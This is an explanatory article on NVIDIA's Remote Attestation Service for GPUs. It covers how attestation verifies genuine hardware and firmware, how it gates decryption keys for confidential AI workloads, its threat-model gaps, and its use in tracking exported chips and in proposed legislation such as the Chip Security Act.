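# NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service and the verification of AI compute

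## How NVIDIA's attestation service checks a GPU

The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is a cloud service that checks signed evidence from a graphics processor (GPU) and returns a signed result. A passing result means that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA product and that its firmware matches a version NVIDIA has approved. NVIDIA launched the service in July 2023 for the H100, a data-centre GPU for AI work, and customers use it to decide whether to trust a rented machine with confidential data. The same check has since been used in tracking exported chips, and there are proposals to use it to verify that AI developers follow rules on training.

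### Why a remote GPU needs checking

Someone who rents a GPU in a data centre never sees it, and the site's operator controls the host machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) lists what a hostile operator could do: tamper with the traffic between the CPU and the GPU, overwrite the GPU's firmware, reassign the card from one customer's machine to another, or remove it. The customer can't rely on ordinary software to check for this, because whoever controls the host can make that software return any answer. Much of what follows relies on this paper, in which researchers at IBM Research and Ohio State University independently reconstructed how NVIDIA's protections work.

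Confidential computing uses hardware to hide code and data from the machine's operator while they are in use. The code runs in an isolated part of the processor or machine called a trusted execution environment (TEE). On a CPU, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV.

To compute, a GPU must hold unencrypted code and data in its own memory, and the operator can access the PCIe link between the GPU and the CPU. Starting with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVIDIA therefore added a protected region of GPU memory, encryption for transfers across the link, and a firewall against the host. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall with a program that read the H100's whole 16-megabyte register space in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential computing on, 99.78%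 of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values. NVIDIA has not published documentation that would show whether this exposure matters.

The GPU cannot provide this protection alone. Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service checks confidential machines, describes the CPU's TEE as the part that establishes trust in the GPU and manages the encrypted channel to it. A customer still needs to know that the protection is on and that the channel connects to a real NVIDIA chip. Customers can check this through attestation, in which a device provides a signed, verifiable statement about its identity and the software it has loaded.

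### One check, step by step

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into fuses on each GPU, and nobody can change it afterwards. When the GPU starts, read-only boot code authenticates the first piece of loadable firmware. The chip mixes its fused secret with measurements of specific firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, so different firmware at this stage yields a different key. The attestation key, rather than the Device Identity Key, signs the evidence. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of firmware, driver or configuration.

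Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA. The lowest is the Attestation Certificate, which contains the public half of the attestation key and is signed with the Device Identity Key. The next four, in ascending order, are the Device Identity Certificate, the Provisioner Certificate, the Model Certificate and NVIDIA's Root Certificate. The GPU supplies the lowest two certificates and the driver supplies the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier (the software that checks the evidence) replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy before checking the signatures up the chain. A counterfeit GPU fails this check because it has no certificate that leads back to NVIDIA.

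The request for evidence includes a nonce, a fresh 32-byte random number that the GPU must include in its response. Without the nonce, an operator could record a good response from a healthy machine and replay it after changing the firmware.

The GPU returns an attestation report signed with the attestation key. Gu and colleagues extracted reports from an H100 and found that each contains 64 measurement records. Each record has a measurement specification, a size field and the hash of one component. A separate block of metadata identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, which is the firmware that the GPU loads from its own flash memory.

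The verifier uses those two identifiers to fetch two Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), the signed files in which NVIDIA publishes the approved measurements. It checks each file's format, verifies its signature through a separate certificate chain, and then compares the 64 records with the reference values. *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA's list of everything a result can contain, also includes a consistency test that the driver and VBIOS files do not both hold an active value for the same record. If a record does not match, the GPU is not in the expected state and the check fails.

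The term "driver" is misleading here. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that the check still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. According to the reply, the measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the GPU firmware that the driver loads onto the chip, and NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". The reply is not a specification, but it explains the user's result. This gap is serious because the kernel driver negotiates the keys that encrypt traffic between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU. Attestation of the virtual machine has to verify the driver instead, and composite attestation combines it with the GPU evidence.

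A correctly signed certificate may no longer be trustworthy, so the verifier also queries NVIDIA's Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service, which classifies each certificate as good, revoked or unknown. The query includes its own nonce to prevent an old reply from being replayed. Gu and colleagues saw the verifier check the device's certificate chain this way before it requested the report. The verifier also checks the certificates of the two reference files' signers. In a sample result that Intel publishes, the certificate chains for the reference files expire in late 2027, but the device's chain expires at the end of the year 9999, so revocation is in practice NVIDIA's only way to withdraw a chip's credentials.

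When the checks are complete, NRAS issues an attestation token. It follows RFC 9711, an internet standard for such tokens, and consists of an overall token and a separate signed token for each device. The overall token includes a hash of each device's claims, so that nobody can swap in another GPU's details. If confidential computing is on, NVIDIA still requires the user or the control software to set a GPU that has passed to a "Ready" state before it accepts a workload.

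Outsiders have seen only part of this sequence. Gu and colleagues intercepted functions in NVIDIA's open-source attestation tools and kernel driver, which gave them real certificate chains and reports. The firmware inside the GPU is closed, so they pieced together what happens there from patents, a conference talk and a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. The 2023 talk assigns attestation to the Foundation Security Processor, a security engine on the chip, but the patents assign it to a different engine, the Secure Processor (SEC2). The engineer's post gives the order in which the engines start, but the researchers could not observe the hand-off between them because it takes place inside the hardware.

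They argue that the choice of engine doesn't affect security, since both engines are within the trusted boundary. This is reasonable for a customer who already trusts NVIDIA's silicon and firmware, but less reassuring for anyone who wants to audit them. The tests used a single H100 attached to one confidential virtual machine, because the test platform did not support several GPUs at once.

### What a token contains

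Intel's sample covers two GPUs from the Blackwell generation, the successor to Hopper. The values below are for the first GPU, except the overall result, which applies to the whole request.

| Claim | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall result (`x-nvidia-overall-att-result`) | true | The attestation succeeded for the request as a whole |
| Measurement result (`measres`) | success | The measurements in the report match the reference values |
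| Secure boot (`secboot`) | true | Secure boot is on |
| Debug status (`dbgstat`) | disabled | The GPU's debug facilities are off |
| Hardware model (`hwmodel`) | GB100 | The model of the chip |
| Device identifier (`ueid`) | a 48-digit number | The identity of this particular GPU |
| Nonce (`eat_nonce`) | dfd20f0d… | The random number for this request |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | The driver release whose reference file applies |
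| VBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | The firmware release whose reference file applies |

Intel recommends using the overall result field for a simple pass-or-fail rule, but a careful customer will also want to check the other fields. Secure boot restricts the GPU to firmware with a valid signature, and open debug facilities could let someone bypass the protections, so NVIDIA's example customer policy requires secure boot on and debugging off. The second GPU in the sample has the same nonce and versions as the first and differs only in its device identifier.

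The verifier fetches the reference file for whatever version the GPU has loaded, so an old release can pass as long as NVIDIA still publishes its file and has not revoked the file's certificate. A customer who wants to exclude a release with a known flaw has to write a policy that rejects it.

Most of the remaining claims record intermediate steps, such as whether the verifier could fetch a reference file or whether a signature was valid. NVIDIA's documentation for one of them, the architecture check, is out of date. It still names only Ampere and Hopper, but in Intel's sample the claim's value is "true" for a Blackwell chip.

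The current version of NVIDIA's list has 31 claims for each GPU, and none of them describes the workload. A GPU training a large model, one answering chatbot queries and an idle one can all produce the same claims. The list also omits how many operations the chip has performed, how long it has been busy, where it is and who operates it. The device identifier identifies a single chip, but linking that chip to an owner requires a sales record or registration from another source. The closest the token comes to describing the GPU's surroundings is an optional list of its links to NVSwitches, the chips that carry data between GPUs in a large server.

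The list also has no explicit field for whether confidential computing is on, even though NVIDIA's newer software can collect evidence from GPUs that run without it. The measurement records include hashes of configuration and may capture the setting.

### Checking through NRAS or locally

A customer can also run the comparison without NRAS. NVIDIA's open-source attestation SDK collects GPU evidence and either checks it locally or sends it to the NRAS cloud service. NVIDIA's *Command Reference* lists local checking as the default for the SDK's command-line tool.

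NVIDIA ranks attestation through NRAS, its cloud service, above local verification and labels it "Most Secure". One apparent reason is that NVIDIA runs NRAS in its own attested enclave, which it describes as isolated from tampering. A customer who runs the local verifier inside a confidential virtual machine and uses the result there gains little from also using NRAS. The benefit is greater when a third party, such as a business partner or regulator, needs the result. The local verifier signs its own tokens, so a third party who receives one needs separate evidence that the verifier was sound, whereas a token from NRAS has NVIDIA's signature.

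A drawback is that verification depends on NRAS responding in time. Intel warns that if NRAS is slow or unavailable, Trust Authority returns an error instead of a token, and that the nonce can expire during a long delay. Availability is not guaranteed for requests made without an NRAS access key.

Local checking still needs two NVIDIA services, RIM for the reference values and OCSP for certificate status. Intel Trust Authority offers local verification as an option, but this replaces only the call to NRAS. For sites without internet access, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, which stores RIM and OCSP data on the customer's premises. It requires a separate agreement with NVIDIA, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. Stored data can go stale, and a revocation has no effect at a site until it reaches the cache there. In its terms for confidential computing, NVIDIA (2026) requires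 companies that serve cached results to their own customers to publish how often they cache them and to pass on news of revocations promptly. All of these methods depend on NVIDIA's root certificate and reference values. This dependence on one company matters more when the check is meant to enforce rules on AI training.

### Releases since 2023

The first version of NRAS, released on 29 July 2023, supported the H100 and returned signed tokens. NVIDIA's *Releases* dates early access to multi-GPU checks to August 2024 and the stable version to October. The multi-GPU checks extended attestation to NVSwitches, which also carry a large model's data. In NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the software checks eight H100s under one nonce and four switches under another. It then tests whether the connections between them match the expected layout before setting the GPUs to Ready.

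NVIDIA marks the reference files for pre-release drivers with the status "certificate hold". Until December 2024 these drivers passed by default, but a customer must now opt in to accept them.

The service added support for Blackwell in January 2025, with the same procedure for a single GPU as on Hopper. In April, it began reporting the expiry, revocation status and reason for any revocation of a device's certificates as separate claims, instead of giving one true-or-false value for the whole certificate check. Version 4.0.6 of August 2025, the latest in the service's release notes, changed how customers authenticate themselves. Red Hat (2026) lists Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, as a future addition to NVIDIA's confidential computing.

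NVIDIA released an alpha of a new C++ version of its attestation SDK in December 2025, version 1.0.0 in January 2026 and version 1.2.0 in March. It deprecated the older Python SDK on 15 March 2026 and ended support for it on 15 September. The C++ version leaves customers to set the GPU to Ready after attestation, which the Python version did automatically. The new SDK also works on GPUs outside confidential computing, so customers can use it to check ordinary data-centre machines.

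### What NVIDIA collects

Each request to NRAS also gives NVIDIA information. The privacy notice covers IP addresses, the GPU's unique identity and the certificates that identify it. NVIDIA says it uses this data to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting. The September 2026 terms add service metadata, device attestation data and telemetry from the SDK. NVIDIA says it will delete the data when it no longer needs them for these purposes, but it sets no fixed retention period.

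NVIDIA can therefore learn more from a check than the customer who receives the token. It gets the chip's identity along with an IP address, which roughly indicates where the request came from. The token's claims include neither the address nor any location derived from it. Having both the address and the chip's identity is clearly useful for tracking exported chips. In that work, Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, relies on NRAS for its integrity checks.

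## Releasing decryption keys only to a verified machine

In confidential computing, a passing result from NRAS usually controls the release of a decryption key. AI companies often sell access to a model over the internet and keep its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, on their own servers. Many business customers would rather run the model on machines they control, so that their data stays there. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its design for confidential containers describes a way to protect both the weights and the data. The developer sends the weights encrypted, and the customer's machine receives the key only after passing attestation.

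### From encrypted weights to a running model

A developer that rents a server with one H100 to run its model may trust its own program and the chip makers' hardware, but not the cloud company that operates the server. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the steps for verifying the server and releasing the decryption key.

The developer packages its program as a container image, a bundle of the program and everything it needs to run, and signs the image. It then encrypts the weights and deposits the key with a key broker, a service that holds secrets and releases them only when attestation satisfies a policy. The cloud company can then store the encrypted weights on its ordinary disks. According to NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, the developer operates the broker or contracts someone else to do so. If the cloud company controlled the broker, it could release the key to any machine.

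The broker also needs reference values for the virtual machine and the program. In NVIDIA's sequence, the software supplier and the cloud company register these values. Anyone who can add a reference value can approve an altered program. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes whoever runs the key-release service responsible for the reference values.

Next, the server starts the container inside a confidential virtual machine, which the CPU measures. Software inside the virtual machine requests the key from the broker, which first sends back a nonce. An agent in the virtual machine then gathers fresh evidence for that nonce: a signed statement from the CPU, which includes the measurement of the virtual machine, and the attestation report from the GPU. The broker's verifier checks the CPU evidence and sends the GPU evidence to NRAS, which returns its signed token. If both results satisfy the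 policy, the broker sends the key over a secure channel into the virtual machine. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory, copies them to the GPU over the encrypted link and starts accepting requests.

This check typically happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow down individual requests, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The encryption does add overhead. In NVIDIA's own test on Blackwell Ultra GPUs with Qwen 3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load.

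A check at startup can also become outdated. If NVIDIA revokes the reference file for a flawed driver the next day, a server that is already running still has the key. The developer can disable the key at the broker, and NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires that the program then fail to decrypt the model when it starts. But NVIDIA's sequence has no step for removing a key from a machine that already has it. A developer who wants tighter control would have to force restarts or repeat the attestation while the program runs.

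### The policy and what breaks it

A policy for this example could consist of six conditions:

- The CPU evidence has a valid signature and the current nonce, and the CPU's firmware is recent enough.
- The measurement of the virtual machine matches the approved image.
- The container image, and the rules for what may happen inside the virtual machine, match the approved build.
- The NRAS token has NVIDIA's signature and the current nonce, and its overall result is true.
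- The GPU has secure boot on, debugging off and confidential computing on.
- The GPU driver and VBIOS are on the developer's list of acceptable releases.

The policy includes the condition on CPU firmware because researchers keep finding flaws in the CPU protections. For example, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw in some AMD processors that someone with administrative privileges on the server could use to compromise a virtual machine's integrity. A firmware update fixes the flaw, and the policy has to require that update.

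An outdated driver can still produce a passing token, but it then fails the condition on releases. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* explains that the lookup fails if NVIDIA has no reference file for that release. In that case, the condition on the NRAS result fails too. The driver runs inside the virtual machine, so if it is part of the measured image, an unapproved version also changes the CPU's measurement. This helps make up for the fact that NVIDIA's own check does not measure the kernel driver.

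An old driver can also make a healthy GPU fail attestation. NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel on a Hopper chip, which changes the measurements. NVIDIA warns that drivers before r550.127.05 do not recognise this repair as legitimate, so the key may be withheld even though nobody tampered with the machine.

If someone has turned on debugging on the GPU, the condition on GPU settings fails. If an operator instead tries to open a debugging session in the container, the rules inside the virtual machine should block it. Loosening those rules beforehand would fail the condition that the rules match the approved build.

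If someone alters the program, the container image no longer matches the approved build, so the broker does not release the key. The GPU still meets every condition set for it, because the chip and its firmware have not changed.

The confidential computing setting is harder to check than the others because NVIDIA's list of claims has no explicit field for it. In NVIDIA's table of failure modes, several components are responsible for catching a GPU in the wrong mode, including the drivers, the management software and the verifier. In NVIDIA's acceptance tests, operators try this fault, as well as an unapproved image and expired certificates, and confirm that the program does not get the key.

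### Identifying the program

NRAS can't detect an altered program because it receives no evidence about the program. That evidence comes from the CPU. When a developer ships a complete virtual machine with the program inside, the CPU's measurement can cover both. With containers, the CPU measures a small virtual machine, and software inside that machine controls which container may run and which requests the host may make to it. In NVIDIA's design, this software is the Kata Agent, which NVIDIA says enforces a fixed policy that stops the host from running unauthorised commands in the container.

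Workload verification therefore needs composite attestation, which combines the CPU evidence about the virtual machine with the GPU evidence. NVIDIA's article on hardware-rooted security describes NRAS as verifying both. In the two implementations below, however, NRAS checks only the GPU evidence, and another verifier checks the CPU evidence.

A matching measurement shows that the program is the approved one, but the developer or customer has to find out separately what it does. NVIDIA's threat model explicitly excludes malicious images from the model's developer, vulnerable code inside the container, and programs that log their users' data. If the source code is public and anyone can rebuild the same image from it, the customer can connect the measurement to code that people have read. For high-assurance uses, NVIDIA suggests source review, outside audits, or evidence of such reproducible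 builds.

The CPU and GPU evidence must also come from the same machine. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could combine valid evidence about a virtual machine with a report from a genuine GPU in another rack, while the weights went to a different device. The nonce does not prevent this, because the operator can pass the same number to both machines.

The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine links the two, because it sets up the encrypted connection to the GPU. If the CPU's measurement covers the driver and the agent, the developer knows that approved software set up this connection and collected the report. The connection is only as trustworthy as the virtual machine, and Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

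The channel that carries the key must also be linked to the evidence. In 2026, researchers reported that one widely used protocol can let a client verify a genuine machine while its data goes to another, according to SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The weakness would also affect GPU systems that rely on that protocol.

### Two implementations

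Intel Trust Authority is a cloud service that returns one token for the whole machine. Client software collects evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU driver and sends both to the service. Trust Authority verifies the CPU evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS, which returns a token. Trust Authority verifies that token's certificate and embeds the token in its own, which has one section for the CPU and another for up to eight GPUs. A key broker can then apply its whole policy to a single token. Intel also offers attestation of the GPU alone, but advises against relying on it as a complete solution.

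The AI company Cohere uses Trust Authority in its product Model Vault Encrypted, where the main secret is the customer's data. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the verifier confirms that the environment's encryption key is bound to the evidence, so the customer can check the result before sending anything. Cohere's *Security Model* says that the customer does not have to trust Cohere or the cloud provider. The customer still has to trust the CPU, the NVIDIA GPU and its firmware, Intel's service and the process that builds the virtual machine's image. *Confidential Inference Paper*, a paper on Anthropic's website, sketches a single system that protects both the customer's data and the developer's weights.

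NVIDIA's confidential containers design uses Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes Trustee as three services. The Key Broker Service receives requests and releases secrets, the Attestation Service verifies evidence, and the Reference Value Provider Service stores the approved values. By default, Trustee sends GPU evidence to NRAS and refuses any request without valid evidence from a trusted execution environment.

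In practice, Trust Authority and Trustee differ mainly in who verifies the CPU evidence. With Trust Authority, Intel verifies it, and the developer has to connect the resulting token to a key broker. With Trustee, the developer can run the CPU check and the key broker on its own premises, but then has to maintain the reference values and protect the administrator accounts. Both designs normally depend on NRAS to verify the GPU.

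Trustee is also the newer option for production use with GPUs. NVIDIA released version 1.0.0 of the confidential containers design in May 2026, according to its *Reference Implementations*. The design supports the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000, with either AMD's or Intel's confidential virtual machines. Every GPU on a server must be in confidential mode, and customers can't split one GPU between several virtual machines. The software is open source, but production use of NVIDIA's confidential computing features requires a licence. Red Hat sells a supported version of Trustee that can verify a GPU through NRAS before a program gets access to the GPU, according to Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover*. NVIDIA lists the GPU features in Red Hat's container product as a technology preview.

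If NRAS is unavailable, a new machine does not get the key. Intel recommends that client software for Trust Authority retry the request. NVIDIA's acceptance tests for the Trustee design require the key to stay locked whenever attestation data is missing or Trustee itself is down, though they do not list an NRAS outage separately. Servers that already have the key can continue, because the check happens at startup. An outage mainly affects new servers, restarts and programs that must move to another machine. Local verification reduces this risk.

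### Which attackers the design covers

NVIDIA is mainly concerned with an attacker who has privileged access at the company that runs the servers. An administrator there should not be able to read the virtual machine's memory, take usable weights from a disk, find the key in the usual secret stores or attach a debugger to the program. Gu and colleagues assume a stronger adversary, the hostile operator described earlier, who can also tamper with the GPU and its traffic.

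Such an adversary can still learn something from a machine that has passed attestation. Gu and colleagues recorded the commands the driver sends to the GPU's control processor and decoded 1,588 types of them. The GPU and driver encrypt the contents of these commands but leave most of the metadata readable in shared memory. A hostile host could follow the activity and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers also logged 4,394 memory transfers on this path and found that large ones took measurably longer, which could reveal their size. They reported the findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata. They did not expose weights or keys, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes side channels, which are leaks through timing and other indirect signs.

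The design also depends on trusting the people who run the key broker. An administrator who changes the policy or the reference values can release the key to an unapproved machine without breaking any encryption, and NVIDIA does not claim to protect against this.

Availability is outside the threat model because the operator controls the power, the network and program scheduling. Encryption can stop the operator from reading the weights, but it can't make the operator run the server. The operator can delete the container or block its connection at any time, so the developer has to rely on a contract for availability.

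Sources differ more on physical attacks. Gu and colleagues allow for an adversary with physical access to the server, and exclude only sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip's package. They argue that dense packaging makes such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA's own threat model excludes all physical attacks.

The broader exclusion matters because researchers with physical access to servers have obtained CPU attestation keys and undermined GPU attestation, as SecurityWeek reported. Intel and AMD replied on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintained the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD also called them out of scope and said it does not plan to provide mitigations.

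A developer that rents from an established cloud company may accept this risk, because the company has its own reasons to guard its buildings and supervise its staff. The risk is greater if the site's operator wants the weights, and greater still if that operator is a state. Neither the CPU evidence nor the NRAS token shows who has physical access to the server, so the developer has to establish that through inspections, contracts or its own control of the site.

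## Using attestation to track exported chips

Export controls depend on a chip's location, which an NRAS token doesn't show. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a buyer in a third country can buy them legally and then ship them to China. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned reports that smugglers and intermediaries divert chips to Chinese-owned companies, and that Chinese developers remotely use chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). NVIDIA's main technical response is its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence.

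### How Fleet Intelligence works

NVIDIA offers the service for free, mainly to help operators spot GPUs that are overheating, idle or about to fail. The operator first installs an agent, a small open-source program, on each server. To enrol the server, the operator creates a token in the service's web interface and gives it to the agent. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the agent exchanges this token for credentials and stores the addresses it will send data to and get nonces from. The server appears in the operator's inventory within about five minutes.

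The agent then streams data on temperature, power, utilisation and errors to NVIDIA's cloud. The agent is read-only, so it can't change how the GPU runs.

For the integrity check, the agent uses the attestation SDK to collect signed measurements from the GPU. NRAS checks them and returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. The check runs once a day or whenever the operator asks. The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can download a report that lists each GPU's current integrity status.

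Fleet Intelligence supports the Vera Rubin, Blackwell and Hopper generations of GPUs, but its attestation works only on Vera Rubin and Blackwell, even though NRAS itself can also check Hopper chips. This limitation matters for export controls because the H200, which the US government still allows into China case by case, is a Hopper chip.

NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, a setup guide for the agent, adds that Fleet Intelligence attests only systems that are not in confidential computing mode. The check therefore doesn't cover a server that uses confidential computing to protect a model's weights, even if the server's GPU passes attestation for the key broker.

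The signed check makes it harder to fake an inventory. An operator who buys 100 GPUs and secretly resells 40 could modify the open-source agent on its servers to report all 100 serial numbers. With Blackwell chips, the false report would fail at the next integrity check, because each GPU has to sign a fresh nonce with its own key and the operator no longer has 40 of those keys. Hopper chips provide no signature to check, so the auditor must rely solely on the operator's software.

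### Estimating where a chip is

A valid signature identifies the chip that produced it, but that chip could be anywhere with a network connection. NVIDIA reportedly estimates location separately, from the time messages take to travel between the customer's machine and NVIDIA's servers. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters story, attributes this account to an NVIDIA official.

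The method works because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a server sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the likely maximum distance to about 1,000 km.

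The 1,500 km limit is firm if the chip itself sent the reply. The 1,000 km figure assumes the signal went through fibre all the way. In practice the chip is usually closer than either distance, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. An operator can make a chip look farther away by adding delay, but can't make it look closer than it is.

How useful this is depends on where the servers are. If NVIDIA had one in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply would rule out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A 30-millisecond reply would put the chip within 4,500 km, or 3,000 km at fibre speed, and a circle of either radius includes much of southern China. Measurements from several servers narrow the area, since the chip has to be inside every server's circle.

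The NVIDIA official described the accuracy as "on par with what other internet-based services can provide", a comparison that gives no margin of error in kilometres. Internet services that estimate a user's location usually get the country right but are less reliable about the city. Country-level accuracy would be enough for most export questions if operators were honest, but an operator who is hiding a chip has a reason to interfere with the measurement.

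The location estimate is much stronger if the chip has to sign the message that the server times. NVIDIA's launch article for the service and the agent's manual describe the signed evidence and the nonces, but neither mentions measuring delay, so they document no link between the location estimate and the signed evidence.

Without such a link, an operator could put an ordinary computer in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, and the GPUs in Shenzhen, China. The computer would answer the timing messages quickly, forward the integrity check's nonce to Shenzhen, and send back the GPUs' genuine signatures. NRAS would pass the chips, and the short delay would suggest they were in Malaysia. If the server timed the signed reply instead, the detour of about 2,600 km each way would add at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 over fibre.

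The time a chip takes to produce a signature makes its distance harder to estimate. If signing took 50 milliseconds and the server made no allowance for this, the maximum possible distance would grow by 7,500 km. The server could subtract a typical signing time, but the result would be precise only if that time hardly varied.

In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, proposed trusted "sentinel" modules that verify a chip's location with cryptographic challenges. A module at a known site nearby could send a challenge and time the chip's signed answer. The signature could link the measured time to a specific chip, and the module's proximity would keep network delays short. Someone would have to install and guard the modules.

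The agent's manual includes one field for a site, the "compute zone", but the operator enters it at enrolment and can later overwrite or clear it. An operator could enter "Johor" for a server in Shenzhen. The manual therefore doesn't support the reading in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, which treats these zones as a sign that the software can detect where the hardware is.

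The IP address that NVIDIA receives with each request is another clue to a chip's location, but it is easy to disguise. Some honest customers will also appear to be in the wrong place, because the agent can run behind a company's proxy server.

### From an optional service to a requirement

NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025, a day after Reuters reported that the company had been demonstrating it privately. The announcement described an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and did not mention smuggling. Lambda and IREN, two companies that rent out GPUs, tried an early version. The service was still optional when it became generally available in May 2026, so a smuggler could avoid it by not installing it.

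That changed on 30 November 2026, when NVIDIA announced that it will require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US. The announcement came the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that calls the wider programme a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls.

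NVIDIA stated the requirement in one sentence, without specifying whether it applies to existing customers or only to new ones, when it starts, or what happens to a company that refuses. The first question matters most, because a rule that covers only new sales would leave out chips already sold unless their owners volunteer. NVIDIA has more leverage over future sales, because a buyer who wants more chips has a reason to agree. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server maker with a hub in Malaysia, who said the company would promise to use the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

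NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. For comparison, the company's own cloud business runs hundreds of thousands. NVIDIA did not break down the Fleet Intelligence total by country or chip generation, so the total doesn't show how many of the GPUs are abroad or how many get the signed check. The requirement also doesn't apply to American cloud companies or to foreign buyers that aren't neoclouds, such as a manufacturer with its own data centre.

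NVIDIA will continue to inspect customer sites after shipment. An inspector can see whether the racks are there, which makes up for the main weakness of the delay estimate. The daily records can help NVIDIA decide which sites to visit.

Neither method reveals who is using a chip remotely. A GPU in Malaysia that a Chinese developer rents over the internet is genuine and in the declared place, so it passes both checks. The Commerce Department addressed this in November 2026 with rules on remote access. The rules also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. NVIDIA said it would apply the remote access rules worldwide. Enforcing the remote access rules depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are.

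### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to put chip tracking into law, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Its central requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within a year of enactment the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism must enable "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as is practicable with techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law.

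The definition of a mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. Summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by companies, and "pings", in which a GPU signals its location when it comes online. The Commerce Department would choose among them. Fleet Intelligence could plausibly qualify as a software mechanism, but the department would have to decide whether its location estimate is reliable enough.

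Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the bill calls for periodic inspections rather than surprise ones. An operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. She also notes that the 2025 version had shorter deadlines.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. He summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". His account is the only evidence of this private assurance, because the representatives put nothing in writing and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

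Other evidence suggests that some form of tracking is feasible, though. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of it (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). NVIDIA has since released Fleet Intelligence and presented it as a way to verify location. The association's doubts are more persuasive for cases where an operator relays messages or disconnects the chip, because nobody has published a test of whether tracking works under those conditions. They are a weak objection to the whole bill, since the Commerce Department could choose site audits instead, which NVIDIA already carries out in some form.

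The dispute is partly about control as well as tracking. NVIDIA said in its December 2025 announcement that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The agent is also read-only, so if NVIDIA found a smuggled chip in China through Fleet Intelligence, it could not switch the chip off. The requirement that Rehman quotes is for verification, which a mechanism could provide without being able to shut a chip down. Foster wants to go further. In 2025 he proposed stopping chips from starting up without a proper export licence, and he now plans a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. NVIDIA would find that much harder to reconcile with its assurance about kill switches.

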